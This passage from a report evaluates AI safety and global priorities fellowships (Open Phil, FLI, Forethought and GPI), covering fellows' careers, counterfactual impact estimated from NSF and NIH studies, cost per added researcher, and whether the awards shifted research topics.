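| Philip Trammell | 2019 | Stanford University (2025 or earlier) | Yes | Yes |
| Brian Jabarian | 2019 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Yes | Doubtful |
| Hayden Wilkinson | 2019 | Postdoc, GPI (2025 or earlier) | Unknown since GPI closed | Yes, while at GPI |
| Basil Halperin | 2022 | Assistant professor, Virginia | Yes | Yes |
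| David Rhys Bernard | 2022 | Programme officer, Coefficient Giving | No | Yes, as a grantmaker |
| Nicholas Emery-Xu | 2022 | UCLA, probably as a PhD student | Counted apart | Partly |

Of the two 2022 fellows with a confirmed job, one stayed in academia and still publishes on a global priorities question. Two fellows from a class of 37 are too few for a useful estimate. Adding the 2019 fellows gives three academics among the five who have left their PhDs, though Wilkinson's case is uncertain and those three are among the easiest members of the class to find.

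Publications are a slightly better guide, because GPI compiled a long list of them when it closed. *History of GPI* lists work by its staff and affiliates, along with outsiders' papers in its working paper series. Four members of the 2022 class appear (Bernard, Heikkinen, Lloyd and Sung), and Maier is probably a fifth, as a co-author of a study of how much children value animals. Four of the 14 from 2019 appear too. Wilkinson has ten entries, Trammell has five, and Petra Kosonen and Tyler John have one each.

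The list leaves out anything a fellow published elsewhere, including Halperin's papers, so the true numbers are higher. It also includes every paper by GPI's own employees, which favours Wilkinson. Still, a few people seem to have written most of the global priorities research by fellows in these classes.

Tracing all of these fellows would now be worthwhile, unlike tracing the Future of Life Institute's fellows. British and European doctorates usually take three or four years, so nearly all the 2022 fellows outside North America should have finished, and so should those who were already well into American PhDs. One person could probably find most of the 34 in a few days.

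### The predoctoral posts

GPI also hired economists as predoctoral fellows. They spent one or two years in Oxford as research assistants to GPI's researchers and members of the economics department, with time for seminars and perhaps a graduate course. Such jobs have become a common way into the best economics programmes, because they give applicants research experience and a recommendation letter from someone admissions committees know. GPI wanted people who intended to become academics in global priorities research, and it discouraged applicants heading for mainstream development economics.

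Its alumni did well. GPI reports 14 placements, at these institutions:

| Region | Placements |
|---|---|
| United States | Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Chicago (two), Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT Sloan |
| Europe | Oxford, London School of Economics (two), Toulouse School of Economics, Zurich |

Several of these are among the hardest economics programmes in the world to get into. GPI does not name the 14 or give the total number of predoctoral fellows, so readers can't work out what share got a place. The list also gives only where people began their doctorates, so it doesn't show whether someone at Chicago went to study extinction risk or labour markets.

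The Georgetown student is very probably Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, a former GPI predoctoral fellow who was a second-year student at Georgetown in 2022 and joined Forethought's class that year. Cugnon de Sévricourt's stated interests by then were macroeconomics and political economy, which show no visible influence from GPI. Later work on global priorities is still possible, since economics students spend most of their first two years on coursework.

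Other predoctoral fellows researched GPI's questions while they were there. Gustav Alexandrie and the economist Maya Eden examined whether reducing the risk of extinction is a uniquely good use of money and found that in standard population models it is not. Eric Chen co-wrote a paper on handing decisions over to AI. If fellows like these keep working on such topics during a PhD at a leading department, the predoctoral posts may prove to be GPI's best investment in economics. The first predoctoral fellows could not have started a PhD much before 2020, so at the usual pace hardly any have been on the academic job market yet.

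### After GPI closed

The student programmes at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had begun to shrink before it closed. GPI awarded its last scholarships in 2023 and ran no fellowship in 2024. It then planned a fellowship for 15 June to 10 July 2025, with a stipend of £5,000 "to be confirmed". The announcement first gave the expected application period as autumn or winter 2024, but further down gave it as autumn or winter 2025, after GPI had closed. The later date may be a typing error or left over from a postponement. GPI's *Current job openings* also announced a programme for 2025.

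There seems to be no public advert, list of fellows or report for the 2025 edition, whereas GPI advertised the 2023 edition on a website for philosophy events, with dates and a deadline. GPI probably cancelled the 2025 edition, though a small programme could have gone ahead without leaving much of a record. If it did, the fellows finished three weeks before GPI shut down and lost the year of follow-up, which had been one of the better features of the scheme.

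GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gives no reason in its history. Its last staff list names four doctoral scholars, Daniel Gallagher, John Mazlich, Patrick Williamson and Michael Wulfsohn. An Atkinson Scholar who started in autumn 2023 would have reached the end of GPI's two years of funding that summer, when the economics department was due to take over. A Parfit Scholar who started at the same time with three years of funding from elsewhere would need GPI's contribution in 2026–27. Oxford presumably honoured these funding commitments, but GPI has not publicly explained the arrangements.

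The closure also ended the jobs that some of the most successful award holders had moved into. Wilkinson, from Forethought's first class, Elliott Thornley, a former Parfit Scholar, and Francis, who won the 2019 philosophy prize, were all GPI postdocs on that last list. Each had gone from a small grant or scholarship to a research post on the same subject. This looks like field-building, but GPI was both the sponsor and the employer. Their next jobs, which are unconfirmed, would be better evidence of whether other universities want specialists in global priorities.

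Some of GPI's activity continues without it. The University of Oxford hosted *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* on 23 and 24 June 2026, with speakers from universities including Bristol, Stockholm, Texas and Hong Kong. The announced themes were advanced AI, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and the long-term future. All the talks were to be philosophical, whereas GPI's 2019 workshop had included both philosophers and economists. A two-day meeting helps people who already have a post or a PhD place, but it doesn't pay anyone or give a student a month with a supervisor.

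The fellowship seems to have no direct successor for philosophers, though economists interested in AI have a partial one. In March 2025 Halperin announced the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, which offers graduate students and early-career researchers money, data, a conference and a community. Its format is close to Forethought and GPI's, and a former fellow helped to publicise it. But it covers only one of GPI's subjects, leaving out others such as population ethics and how long a philanthropist should wait before giving.

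## How much of this would have happened without the fellowships?

Most of it would probably have happened without the fellowships. In the best studies of comparable awards, a fellowship raised people's chances of a later research post or grant by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points, and many of those who narrowly missed out still had research careers. None of the three sets of funders appears to have published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned down, so any estimate for these fellowships must rely on studies of other awards.

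### Fast finishers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the country's largest graduate fellowship programme. *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014) reports that fellows who completed a doctorate took 5.95 years on average, compared with 6.69 years for American doctorates in the same fields. The evaluation also compared fellows with applicants of similar quality who did not get the award, and found no effect on the time to finish, so the gap of about nine months arose because NSF had picked people who would have been quick anyway.

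The nine-month difference existed before the award, so it is a selection effect. The effect that matters to a donor is the counterfactual one, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money.

Selection effects are likely to be large in the Open Phil AI Fellowship, because Open Philanthropy chose people for academic excellence and an existing interest in AI's long-term impacts, which are about the best predictors of an academic career and of risk-relevant work. Of the five people Open Philanthropy lists in the 2021 class, four were already doing PhDs at Stanford, Berkeley or MIT, and Collin Burns was about to start one at Berkeley. Such departments normally fund the students they admit, so without the fellowship most of these people would probably have done the same doctorate, paid for by a supervisor's grant or by teaching.

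FLI's fellowships are more likely than the Forethought Foundation's to have changed what their recipients did. FLI took existing students only if they would otherwise lack funding for work on AI existential safety, whereas Forethought's stipend was too small to pay for a PhD.

### The cost of one more person

Suppose that half of 40 Open Phil fellows end up doing risk-relevant work, and that the grants cost $8.7 million in total. If 40 percent of all the fellows would have done such work without the award, the fellowship added four people, at about $2.2 million each. If only 10 percent would have, it added 16, at about $540,000 each. These percentages are illustrative, since the later jobs of most fellows are unconfirmed and nobody knows what they would have done otherwise.

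| Share who would have done the work anyway | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | $540,000 |
| 20% | 12 | $730,000 |
| 30% | 8 | $1.1 million |
| 40% | 4 | $2.2 million |
| 45% | 2 | $4.4 million |
| 50% | 0 | No one added |

The same 20 people have the same jobs in every row, so even tracing all the fellows perfectly would not show which row is right. The cost per person differs by a factor of eight between the first row and the fifth. Dividing the budget by the 20 successes gives $435,000 each, which is correct only if none of them would have done the work without the award.

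The sum also treats the whole grant as spent on the fellow, which isn't quite true. When an outside fellowship pays for a student, the university keeps money it would have spent on that student. Administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that NSF's awards had freed funds for other students. So part of Open Philanthropy's $8.7 million probably paid, in effect, for other machine learning students at places like Berkeley and Stanford, who may have had no interest in catastrophic risk.

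Counting the researchers that fellowships added to the field leaves out other effects. A fellow who would have worked on AI safety anyway might do it better with more time and a computing budget, and that improvement could be worth more than an extra mediocre researcher. But if a frontier lab has ten places on its safety team, a fellow who takes one may displace the eleventh-best applicant. The fellowship would then have changed the fellow's career but added only the difference in quality between the two people.

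### Where other graduates go

Any claim about alumni can first be checked against what happens to graduates in general. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers degrees from university computing departments in the US and Canada in the 2024–25 academic year. Among new US computing PhDs whose type of job was known, 61.7 percent went to industry, 32.2 percent to academia and 2.9 percent to government. The departments did not know where 578 of the 2,093 graduates went, so the true academic share could be anywhere from 23 to 51 percent.

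For AI specifically, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the previous edition of the same survey. Of the new AI PhDs of 2024 in the US and Canada, 62.75 percent went to industry and 31.59 percent to academia. Between 2022 and 2024, the number going to industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. Among those who went to academia, government or industry, the industry share fell from 77 to 65 percent.

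Among computing departments that reported every year, the share of new PhDs going into industry rose from 54.8 percent in 2024 to 61.4 percent in 2025. That change is bigger than the effect most good studies find for winning a fellowship, so evaluations should compare fellows with people who graduated in the same year.

The 2018 Open Phil class is the only one with every member traced, and four of its seven members work at universities. If 32 percent of graduates normally become academics, a random group of seven would include four or more about 15 percent of the time. At the 2022 rate for AI PhDs, about 22 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. The class therefore looks somewhat more academic than usual, although the surveys count first jobs and the class figure counts latest known jobs. But Open Philanthropy picked these seven partly for academic excellence, so they were not a random group.

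The equivalent figures for philosophers and economists are much rougher. Karnes, writing for the Council of Graduate Schools, reports that only about a third of PhDs in all fields work in academia, based on more than 25,000 responses from alumni of 75 universities. The share is probably higher in philosophy, because companies rarely recruit philosophers the way they recruit engineers. Economists have good alternatives in government, central banks and technology companies. Three of the five traced global priorities fellows who had left their PhDs were academics at last report. That is more than a third, but five people are too few to show a difference.

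Risk-relevant work has no comparable base rate. The share of all computing PhDs who go on to do it must be low, but fellowship recipients have to be compared with other students who would volunteer to write two pages on why AI might be dangerous, and the share among those students is surely much higher.

### Students who just missed an NSF fellowship

NSF publishes the names of its honorable mentions, the applicants it praises but does not fund, so researchers can compare them with winners. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) matched winners from 1995 to 2005 with honorable mentions of the same gender, in the same field and year, and at similar universities. They also matched them on whether they had published. The sample included 3,678 people, about half of them winners. The honorable mentions mostly worked as research or teaching assistants instead.

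| Outcome | Winners | Honorable mentions | Estimated effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a PhD | 87% | 82% | 2.5 points |
| First job was a postdoc | 47% | 41% | 5.7 points |
| First job was in academic research | 54% | 48% | 4.3 points |
| First job was on the tenure track | 11% | 11% | None detected |

The last column adjusts for further differences, such as department ranking. This halves the five-point gap in PhD completion, which suggests that much of the winners' apparent advantage had other causes, even among people whom NSF had judged nearly equal.

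The estimates may still be slightly too high. NSF's reviewers read essays and reference letters that Graddy-Reed and colleagues could not see, and if reviewers can spot promise, some of that promise will look like an effect of the money. An honorable mention is also a minor honour that may have helped those who received one, which would bias the estimates downward.

Winners also published more, gained more citations and worked with more co-authors. Winning made students about four percentage points more likely to publish with their adviser, although some people had feared that students with independent money would work less closely with their advisers and learn less.

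The most productive tenth of students did not publish more papers because of the fellowship, though they may have gained citations. This is only weak evidence against a programme that looks for stars, because the group was chosen by publications over the whole period, including after the award, and so would include anyone whom the fellowship had turned into a top performer. A better clue comes from earlier work on the life sciences by some of the same researchers, who found that students with no publications before the award accounted for most of the gain.

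Bartolone and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different method. They surveyed 10,213 fellows and honorable mentions from 1994 to 2011, with a response rate of 78 percent. They left out the fellows whom reviewers had rated most highly and compared the second tier of winners with honorable mentions from the same tier, giving more weight to people who resembled the other group. The award made students more likely to finish a PhD within ten years, and afterwards they published more and won more grants. Fellows also reported more freedom to choose their own projects.

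The award had some drawbacks for fellows, who applied for fewer grants as students and had fewer opportunities for training in research, teaching or policy. Writing grant applications is useful practice for a future professor, but a student with three years of guaranteed money has less reason to do it.

### Postdocs, and a problem with cutoffs

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications for postdoctoral fellowships, which allows a cleaner comparison. If NIH funds everyone above a certain score, applicants just above and just below it should be almost identical, apart from the money. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied it to all applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication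 over the next five years, an increase of 20 percent.

The design depends on NIH using the line to decide whom to fund, but about one decision in eight did not follow the scores. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, learned from interviews with NIH staff that the staff picked some applicants with worse scores who suited an institute's priorities, and passed over others with better scores. The people just above and below the line may therefore differ in whatever made the staff prefer one to the other.

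Heggeness and colleagues instead compared winners with similar applicants who were turned down, using review scores in some of their comparisons, among 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent career in biomedicine, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. It also made people about ten points more likely to apply to NIH again, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping them applying.

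The researchers argue that differences they couldn't see between applicants matter little, because NIH couldn't see them either. That isn't entirely convincing, since NIH staff read the full application and discussed it in meetings, whereas the researchers had a score and some background data. Their measure of success is also narrow. A scientist who left for a drug company, or who ran a laboratory on a foundation's money, would count as a failure.

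Unsuccessful applicants could still work on a mentor's grant, join a training programme, apply to a foundation or try again, so the study measures the value of having one's own fellowship and project, not the value of doing a postdoc at all. On the latter, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites evidence that people who did a postdoc in biomedicine had lower lifetime earnings than those who skipped it.

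### Awards that seem to do much more, or nothing

Some studies report far larger benefits. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) describes Danish research in which grant winners were twice as likely as rejected applicants to become full professors. It also covers European grants for new research leaders, which other researchers have described as career-defining. But many rejected applicants were never close to winning, and a good panel would choose people who were more likely to become professors even if the grants didn't help them.

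*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared recipients of Russian grants in medicine with rejected applicants and found that the grants had no effect on publications or citations. Pooling this result with studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The author attributed even that to the way young scientists mature, since someone who publishes twice as fast as a rival before the competition will usually extend that lead afterwards, with or without a grant.

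Economics may be similar. Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite Arora and Gambardella (2005), who found a modest benefit from grants to economists but argued that the research would have happened anyway. This is plausible because many economists need little more than data, a computer and time, and it is even more plausible for philosophers.

### What carries over to small awards with a mission

If the Open Phil AI Fellowship raised the chance of an academic research job by the same 4.3 percentage points as NSF's, it would have added 1.7 academics among 40 fellows, at about $5 million each. An effect of eight points, near the top of the range for NIH, would have added about three, at $2.7 million each. The optimistic version of the earlier example, at $540,000 per person, assumes an effect of 40 points, which is far larger than any of these careful comparisons found.

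A mission-driven award could do better, for two reasons. NSF was trying to help people do science, which nearly all of them were going to do anyway, since 87 percent of honorable mentions with a known first job went into research. Far fewer strong machine learning students would work on catastrophic risk by default, at least in 2018, so an award had more room to change what they did. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring its fellows together. One NSF fellow complained of isolation and a lack of peer support, and for someone whose department regards AI risk as science fiction, knowing a few others who take it seriously could matter more than the stipend.

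Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Several early Open Phil fellows had already won or shared best-paper awards, whereas NSF's money seems to have helped mainly people without publications. AI companies also now compete for fellows, which they did not do for NSF's winners from 1995 to 2005, and a stipend that ends with the PhD does not make a professor's salary more attractive afterwards.

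The Global Priorities Fellowship could be worth funding even if its effect were tiny. A year's stipend was worth about $6,300, so if one fellow in a hundred joined the field because of it, each additional person would cost about $630,000 in stipends. That is close to the optimistic version of the Open Phil example. But a study of even a few hundred people could not detect an effect of one percentage point, so a donor who believes in such a programme has to rely on argument rather than data.

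Comparing winners with losers also misses any effect the competition has on both. One person who received an honorable mention from NSF said that applying had helped clarify their research interests. Open Philanthropy had 397 applicants for the class of 2021, all of whom had to think about how their research related to AI's long-term impacts. If this drew one in a hundred of them into the subject, the call for applications added about four people at almost no cost, as many as the whole fellowship added in the pessimistic example.

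### Asking people what influenced them

A simpler method is to ask the people involved, as Graddy-Reed and colleagues did with an open question to a sample of NSF applicants and advisers. Of those who responded, 63 percent mentioned benefits of the programme, 31 percent were neutral and 7 percent mentioned drawbacks. One fellow wrote that the award had "certainly helped" in getting a faculty position. But the same researchers found no effect of the award on whether people's first job was on the tenure track.

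The fellow may be right, since an average effect of zero is compatible with some people gaining and others losing. But another respondent, who got only an honorable mention, was "really glad" not to have won, because having to raise money elsewhere had led to independence and success. Both people had done well and credited the result of the competition, but neither could observe the career they would have had with a different result.

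In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing longtermist work, or seemed likely to, about what had led them there. Such a survey can help a funder notice a book or a course it had overlooked, but it is much less useful for measuring a fellowship's effect, because it starts with people who reached the field. Even if 20 fellows who work on AI risk all call the award important, the survey will not include the rejected applicants who reached the same jobs without it.

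Several funders can take full credit for the same career. A researcher might honestly say that a book, a student group, a summer programme and a fellowship were each essential. If the four funders behind them each divided their budget by the number of careers they claimed, all four would underestimate the cost per career. Recipients may also overstate a funder's influence if they hope to apply to it again.

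Recipients can answer questions about facts more reliably than questions about influence. They can look up the answer to "What other funding offers did you have that spring?" To answer "Would you have worked on alignment anyway?", they have to imagine a different life, and eight years later they will probably imagine one that fits how things turned out. It would be better still to ask applicants, before they know the result, what they will do if rejected.

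### The study these funders could run

Open Philanthropy received more than 1,100 applications for its first four classes. Unlike NSF, it does not publish the names of applicants who narrowly missed out, so only Open Philanthropy, or someone it gives access to the applications, could compare them with the recipients.

To estimate the fellowships' effect, a researcher could start with the shortlists and match each fellow with two rejected applicants from the same year whom the application readers had rated almost as highly, and who were similar in stage of PhD, university and publications. The two-page statements would be the most valuable documents. Someone who doesn't know who won could score them for how seriously each applicant already took catastrophic risk, and the researcher could match on that score too. The NSF and NIH studies had no equivalent, and without it a comparison would mostly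 show that people interested in AI risk tend to work on it.

Another person would then find out what everyone does now, using the same rules and effort for both groups. Otherwise the fellows would seem more successful because their names and biographies are public, which makes them easier to trace. An assistant could remove any mention of the fellowship from each CV before a judge decides whether the person's work is risk-relevant. For 120 people, this would take a few weeks and cost very little compared with $8.7 million.

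Open Philanthropy considered every fellowship applicant for its separate early-career programme, so some rejected applicants may still have received its money. The study should record those grants. If many of the near-misses received them, a small difference between the groups would mean only that the fellowship added little to other sources of funding, not that funding students is useless.

With 40 fellows, 80 near-misses and a base rate of 40 percent, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. A study of that size could distinguish an effect of 40 points from one of 10, which is enough to choose between the two versions of the cost example, but it could not distinguish 10 points from zero. Detecting a five-point effect reliably would take about 1,500 people in each group, more than all of these programmes have ever funded.

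If FLI reopens its fellowships, it could test their effect more rigorously. Its panel could choose the clear winners as before and draw lots among the applicants it finds hard to separate, which would remove the selection effect among those in the draw. FLI would also need permission from everyone on the shortlist to contact them later. Bartolone and colleagues urged NSF to keep up-to-date records of both its fellows and its honorable mentions, because people from the older classes had been hard to find. At FLI's recent rate of two or three technical PhD awards a year, though, it would take well over a decade to reach 40 lottery winners, so it would make sense to pool the results with another funder's.

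The global priorities fellowships may be the best place to begin, because most of their fellows should have finished their PhDs. The rejected applicants probably did doctorates too, so university websites would help find them. But the Global Priorities Institute has closed, and someone at Oxford or Forethought would first have to find out who still has the applications and whether the applicants' privacy rights allow this use.

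## Did the fellowships shape research topics and conclusions?

The funders seem to have done more to select researchers than to change their work. Of ten fellows with a visible record before and after the award, six kept working on the same questions, two moved closer to their funder's concerns and two moved away from them. There is no evidence that an award caused either move towards the funder's concerns. There is also little direct evidence that donors limited anyone's conclusions, although critics make a good argument that a funder can influence conclusions just by choosing whom to pay.

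A funder can increase research on a topic by funding people who already work on it, by drawing in people who would otherwise have studied something else, or by making it respectable enough that students and professors it has never paid feel safe taking it up. Funding people already in the field is easiest but usually adds the least, because much of their research would have happened anyway. Making a topic respectable could add the most, because the funder doesn't have to pay the extra researchers, but this effect is very hard to detect.

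### Ten fellows before and after

The table compares the interests in ten fellows' biographies, written around the time of the award, with their later work.

| Fellow | Award | Interests around the time of the award | Later work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Gauthier | Open Phil 2018 | Language systems that are robust and easy to interpret | Speech, grammar and the brain | Away |
| Noam Brown | Open Phil 2018 | Strategic reasoning in games such as poker | Diplomacy, then models that reason at length | None |
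| Cynthia Chen | Open Phil and FLI 2022 | Aligning AI when human feedback is sparse | Limits of learning from human feedback | None |
| Usman Anwar | Open Phil and FLI 2022 | What makes alignment difficult | Limits of learning from human feedback | None |
| Zhijing Jin | Open Phil and FLI 2022 | Robust and explainable language models | The same, plus cooperation between AI agents | Wider |
| Hayden Wilkinson | Forethought 2019 | Ethics in an infinite universe | The same, plus tiny chances of huge value | Wider |
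| Philip Trammell | Forethought 2019 | Charitable funds that grow for centuries | The same, plus AI and economic growth | Wider |
| Leora Sung | Forethought 2022 | Whether to save the greater number | Time bias and altruism | Perhaps closer |
| Basil Halperin | Forethought 2022 | Monetary economics and growth | The same, plus AI | Closer |
| Nicholas Emery-Xu | Forethought 2022 | AI's effect on innovation, and technology races | AI governance, then computing in firms | Perhaps away |

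These ten fellows are not a random sample. A fellow who left research in 2021 has no later papers to compare, so the table leaves out the people whose work changed most.

Chen and Anwar are clear cases of the fellowship selecting people already committed to a topic. Both wanted to align AI with human preferences before the award, and a year later they co-wrote a paper on problems with the main method for doing this. Several others in their class were just as committed. Open Philanthropy mentioned in its announcement that Chen and Lauro Langosco had interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and that Erik Jenner had worked on reward learning there.

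Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld were interested in the subject before they won Buterin fellowships, Treutlein in 2022 and Oesterheld in 2023. The Global Priorities Institute lists a 2021 article in *The Journal of Philosophy* that they wrote with two others and William MacAskill, a GPI philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism. It discusses how an altruist should act when unsure which theory of rational choice is right.

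Jin's case shows how hard it can be to tell a new topic from a new description of an old one. Jin's 2022 biography described work on making language models robust and explainable as part of "inner alignment", and work on making them follow human values as part of "outer alignment". Alignment researchers use "inner alignment" for whether a system adopts the goal its developers trained it on, and "outer alignment" for whether the developers chose the right goal. But people who study language technology had wanted robust and explainable models for years without using either term.

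The Future of Life Institute now lists, among the safety papers from Jin's lab, one on how online content moderation differs between countries. The lab's two papers on cooperation look more like a real addition to its research. In the second, from 2025, language models that reason before answering became free-riders in games where each player can contribute to a common pot. An award reserved for AI existential safety gives a student a reason to describe existing work in those terms, and anyone who counted papers by keyword would mistake the new description for a change of topic.

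Forethought's first fellows mostly kept the research interests they already had. Wilkinson was asking whether longtermism can be justified in an infinite universe, and in 2025 he and Christian Tarsney published a chapter on the same question. Trammell already worked with GPI. According to the Forethought Foundation, Tyler John was writing a dissertation that defended votes for future generations. He then wrote a paper with MacAskill on longtermist reforms to political institutions. Petra Kosonen was running a reading group on global priorities research in Oxford, and Signe Savén was on the board of Effective Altruism Sweden. Given these existing interests, it would have been surprising if the fellows had stopped writing about the long-run future.

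Harry Lloyd, of the 2022 class, is a harder case. GPI published his working paper on time discounting in 2021, so he cannot have got the topic from the 2022 fellowship, but he might have got it from GPI. Lloyd had been an undergraduate at Oxford, and he must have been in touch with the institute by the time it published his paper. He may also have taken part in one of its earlier programmes, for which there seem to be no complete lists of participants. Forethought picked someone already working on the topic, but it worked so closely with GPI that it may be fairer to treat them as one sponsor, which could have influenced Lloyd before 2022.

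The fellowship might have influenced Sung's choice of topic. Her thesis was about whether we should save the greater number when we can't save everyone, and her article in *Mind* two years later was about time bias, which is closer to GPI's interests. GPI includes the article in its publication list although she was neither on its staff nor an affiliate, which suggests that an earlier version appeared in its working paper series. But her biography from 2022 already mentions an interest in the philosophical foundations of effective altruism, so any shift was small.

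Halperin moved further, from monetary policy towards AI, and so did Brian Jabarian of the 2019 class. Neither man's biography had mentioned AI. It is hard to credit the fellowship for this, because many economists with no connection to Oxford became interested in the same questions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Forethought may have helped these two recognise the importance of these questions sooner, or it may have had no effect on them.

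Most of the 2022 fellows had little room to change their research topics. John Sturm was in the sixth year of a PhD at MIT on taxes and economic sanctions, and £5,000 would not have justified starting again. The five who had yet to begin a doctorate had the most freedom. Three of them, Karri Heikkinen, Fergus McCormack and Rafael Ruiz de Lira, were about to start one and were already interested in Forethought's questions. According to the Forethought Foundation, Heikkinen was going to study longtermism, McCormack listed existential risk as an interest, and Ruiz de Lira had founded an organisation to promote effective altruism in the Spanish-speaking world. The other two, Gautam Vyas and Tom Harris, were master's students in economics whose biographies mention no such interest, so the fellowship could have influenced them more. What these two went on to study is unconfirmed.

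Supervisors probably influenced the AI fellows' topics more than funders did. Lydia T. Liu, Smitha Milli, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan, who won Open Philanthropy awards in three different years, were all at Berkeley and had Moritz Hardt as an adviser. Their biographies all mention systems whose users or surroundings react to them. Loan applicants, for example, may change their behaviour once they learn how a program scores their credit. Open Philanthropy found this research group attractive and kept choosing people from it, but it can't have given all four students the same unusual interest.

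There seem to be no published interviews or thesis prefaces in which a fellow credits one of these awards with changing their topic. People usually thank their funders in a thesis, but an acknowledgment is evidence only of who funded the work, not of whether the funding influenced it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Economic research on established scientists makes the lack of visible movement less surprising. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how researchers respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside money for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers had data on how much money each call offered, how closely its topic resembled a scientist's earlier work, and whether that scientist applied.

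If scientists chose topics only for the money, a larger sum would attract people from distant topics. If changing direction is hard, most applicants will come from related topics, whatever the sum. But a larger sum also draws more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so a scientist might stay away because of the competition rather than the topic. Myers's model of the decision to apply accounts for this.

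Scientists' similarity to the topic mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile are already closer to the topic than most, so even those fairly close to it rarely applied.

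Myers estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction, in a draft whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A change of one standard deviation, which Myers considers small, takes four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published article's abstract describes the amount only as substantial, so the exact figure deserves less confidence than the general finding.

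Students should be easier than professors to move to a new research topic. A professor who changes topic gives up specialised equipment, trained staff and a reputation among grant reviewers in the old field, none of which a first-year student has. This favours offering fellowships before the PhD begins, as FLI did when it reimbursed shortlisted applicants for their application fees.

A strange topic could be riskier for a student than for a professor with tenure. A professor can take a grant for a side project while most of the laboratory carries on as before, but a student usually has one thesis and needs a supervisor who can judge it. An economics student also has to impress hiring committees with a single main paper.

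If getting a student to change topics cost a tenth as much as getting one of Myers's scientists to do so, the price would be $100,000 a year. That is twice what an Open Phil fellow received for living and research costs, and about 16 times Forethought's £5,000 stipend. The comparison is crude, because the tenth is a guess and an NIH grant pays for much more than one person's time. But the cost per student would have to be much lower still for £5,000 to change many people's topics.

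NIH also paid only those who proposed work on the named topic. Open Philanthropy let its fellows change topics freely within AI, so once they had the award, they had no direct financial reason to move towards safety. Any pressure to do so came when they applied or, later, from other fellows. FLI's awards are much more like NIH's calls, since applicants had to propose research that met its definition of AI existential safety. If any of these programmes paid people to change topics, it was probably FLI's, and the fellows most likely to have changed were existing PhD students who lacked other funding for safety work. FLI does not identify which of its fellows were in that position.

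High switching costs create a dilemma for funders. The cheapest people to recruit already work close to the topic, such as a philosopher who studies aggregation and might be willing to write about future generations. But they are also the most likely to take up the topic without help. Recruiting someone who studies placebo treatments would be a more impressive change, but it would take more money than any of these funders offered.

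In Myers's study, the scientists who pursued NIH's targeted grants appeared to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting a topic. The same could be true of students who apply for a fellowship with an unusual mission, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Making the topic respectable

In 2018, an economics PhD student who wanted to write about human extinction would have had trouble finding a precedent to show a sceptical adviser. A student today could point to Charles Jones's 2024 article in *American Economic Review: Insights*, which weighs economic growth from AI against existential risk. Jones is one of the GPI affiliates on the institute's publication list, but his article helps because he was a well-known growth economist long before GPI existed. This kind of prestige mostly comes from senior researchers rather than the junior ones the fellowships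 paid.

Trammell has probably done more than any other fellow to make such work normal in economics. He and Anton Korinek have an article on growth under transformative AI forthcoming in the *Annual Review of Economics*, which economists read to catch up on subjects outside their own. In philosophy, *Ethics* published Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism in 2022. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be better than a smaller gain that is certain. A student can now publish a disagreement with Wilkinson in a good journal without first explaining why the question matters.

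In machine learning, too much else happened at the same time to isolate the fellowships' effect. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces the arrival of longtermist ideas about AI in the mainstream partly to 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent large sums supporting them through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his company went bankrupt, but news coverage and government interest continued to grow, and ChatGPT was released soon afterwards. The 41 Open Phil fellows were a small influence by comparison, and only a few of them explicitly worked on alignment before 2022.

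Ahmed and her colleagues also describe an imaginary career that they consider realistic. An undergraduate in computer science joins a student group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, spends time on online forums, decides to work on risks from AI, and takes a job building language models at a company. This path doesn't include a PhD fellowship. If it is typical, friends and books had persuaded most fellowship applicants some years before they applied.

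To see whether the fellowships made their topics more respectable, one could compare departments with several fellows to similar departments with none, and check where other students began writing dissertations on the same topics. But the Open Phil fellows were concentrated at Berkeley and Stanford, which would probably have taken up AI safety early anyway. Forethought's fellows were more spread out, which makes their programme easier to study this way, though a single student with a small stipend is unlikely to change a department.

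### Did donors limit what fellows could conclude?

A funder can reasonably choose which questions to fund. A cancer charity, for example, doesn't have to fund malaria research. The worry about longtermist donors is that they might also influence the answers, or fund only questions that assume part of the answer.

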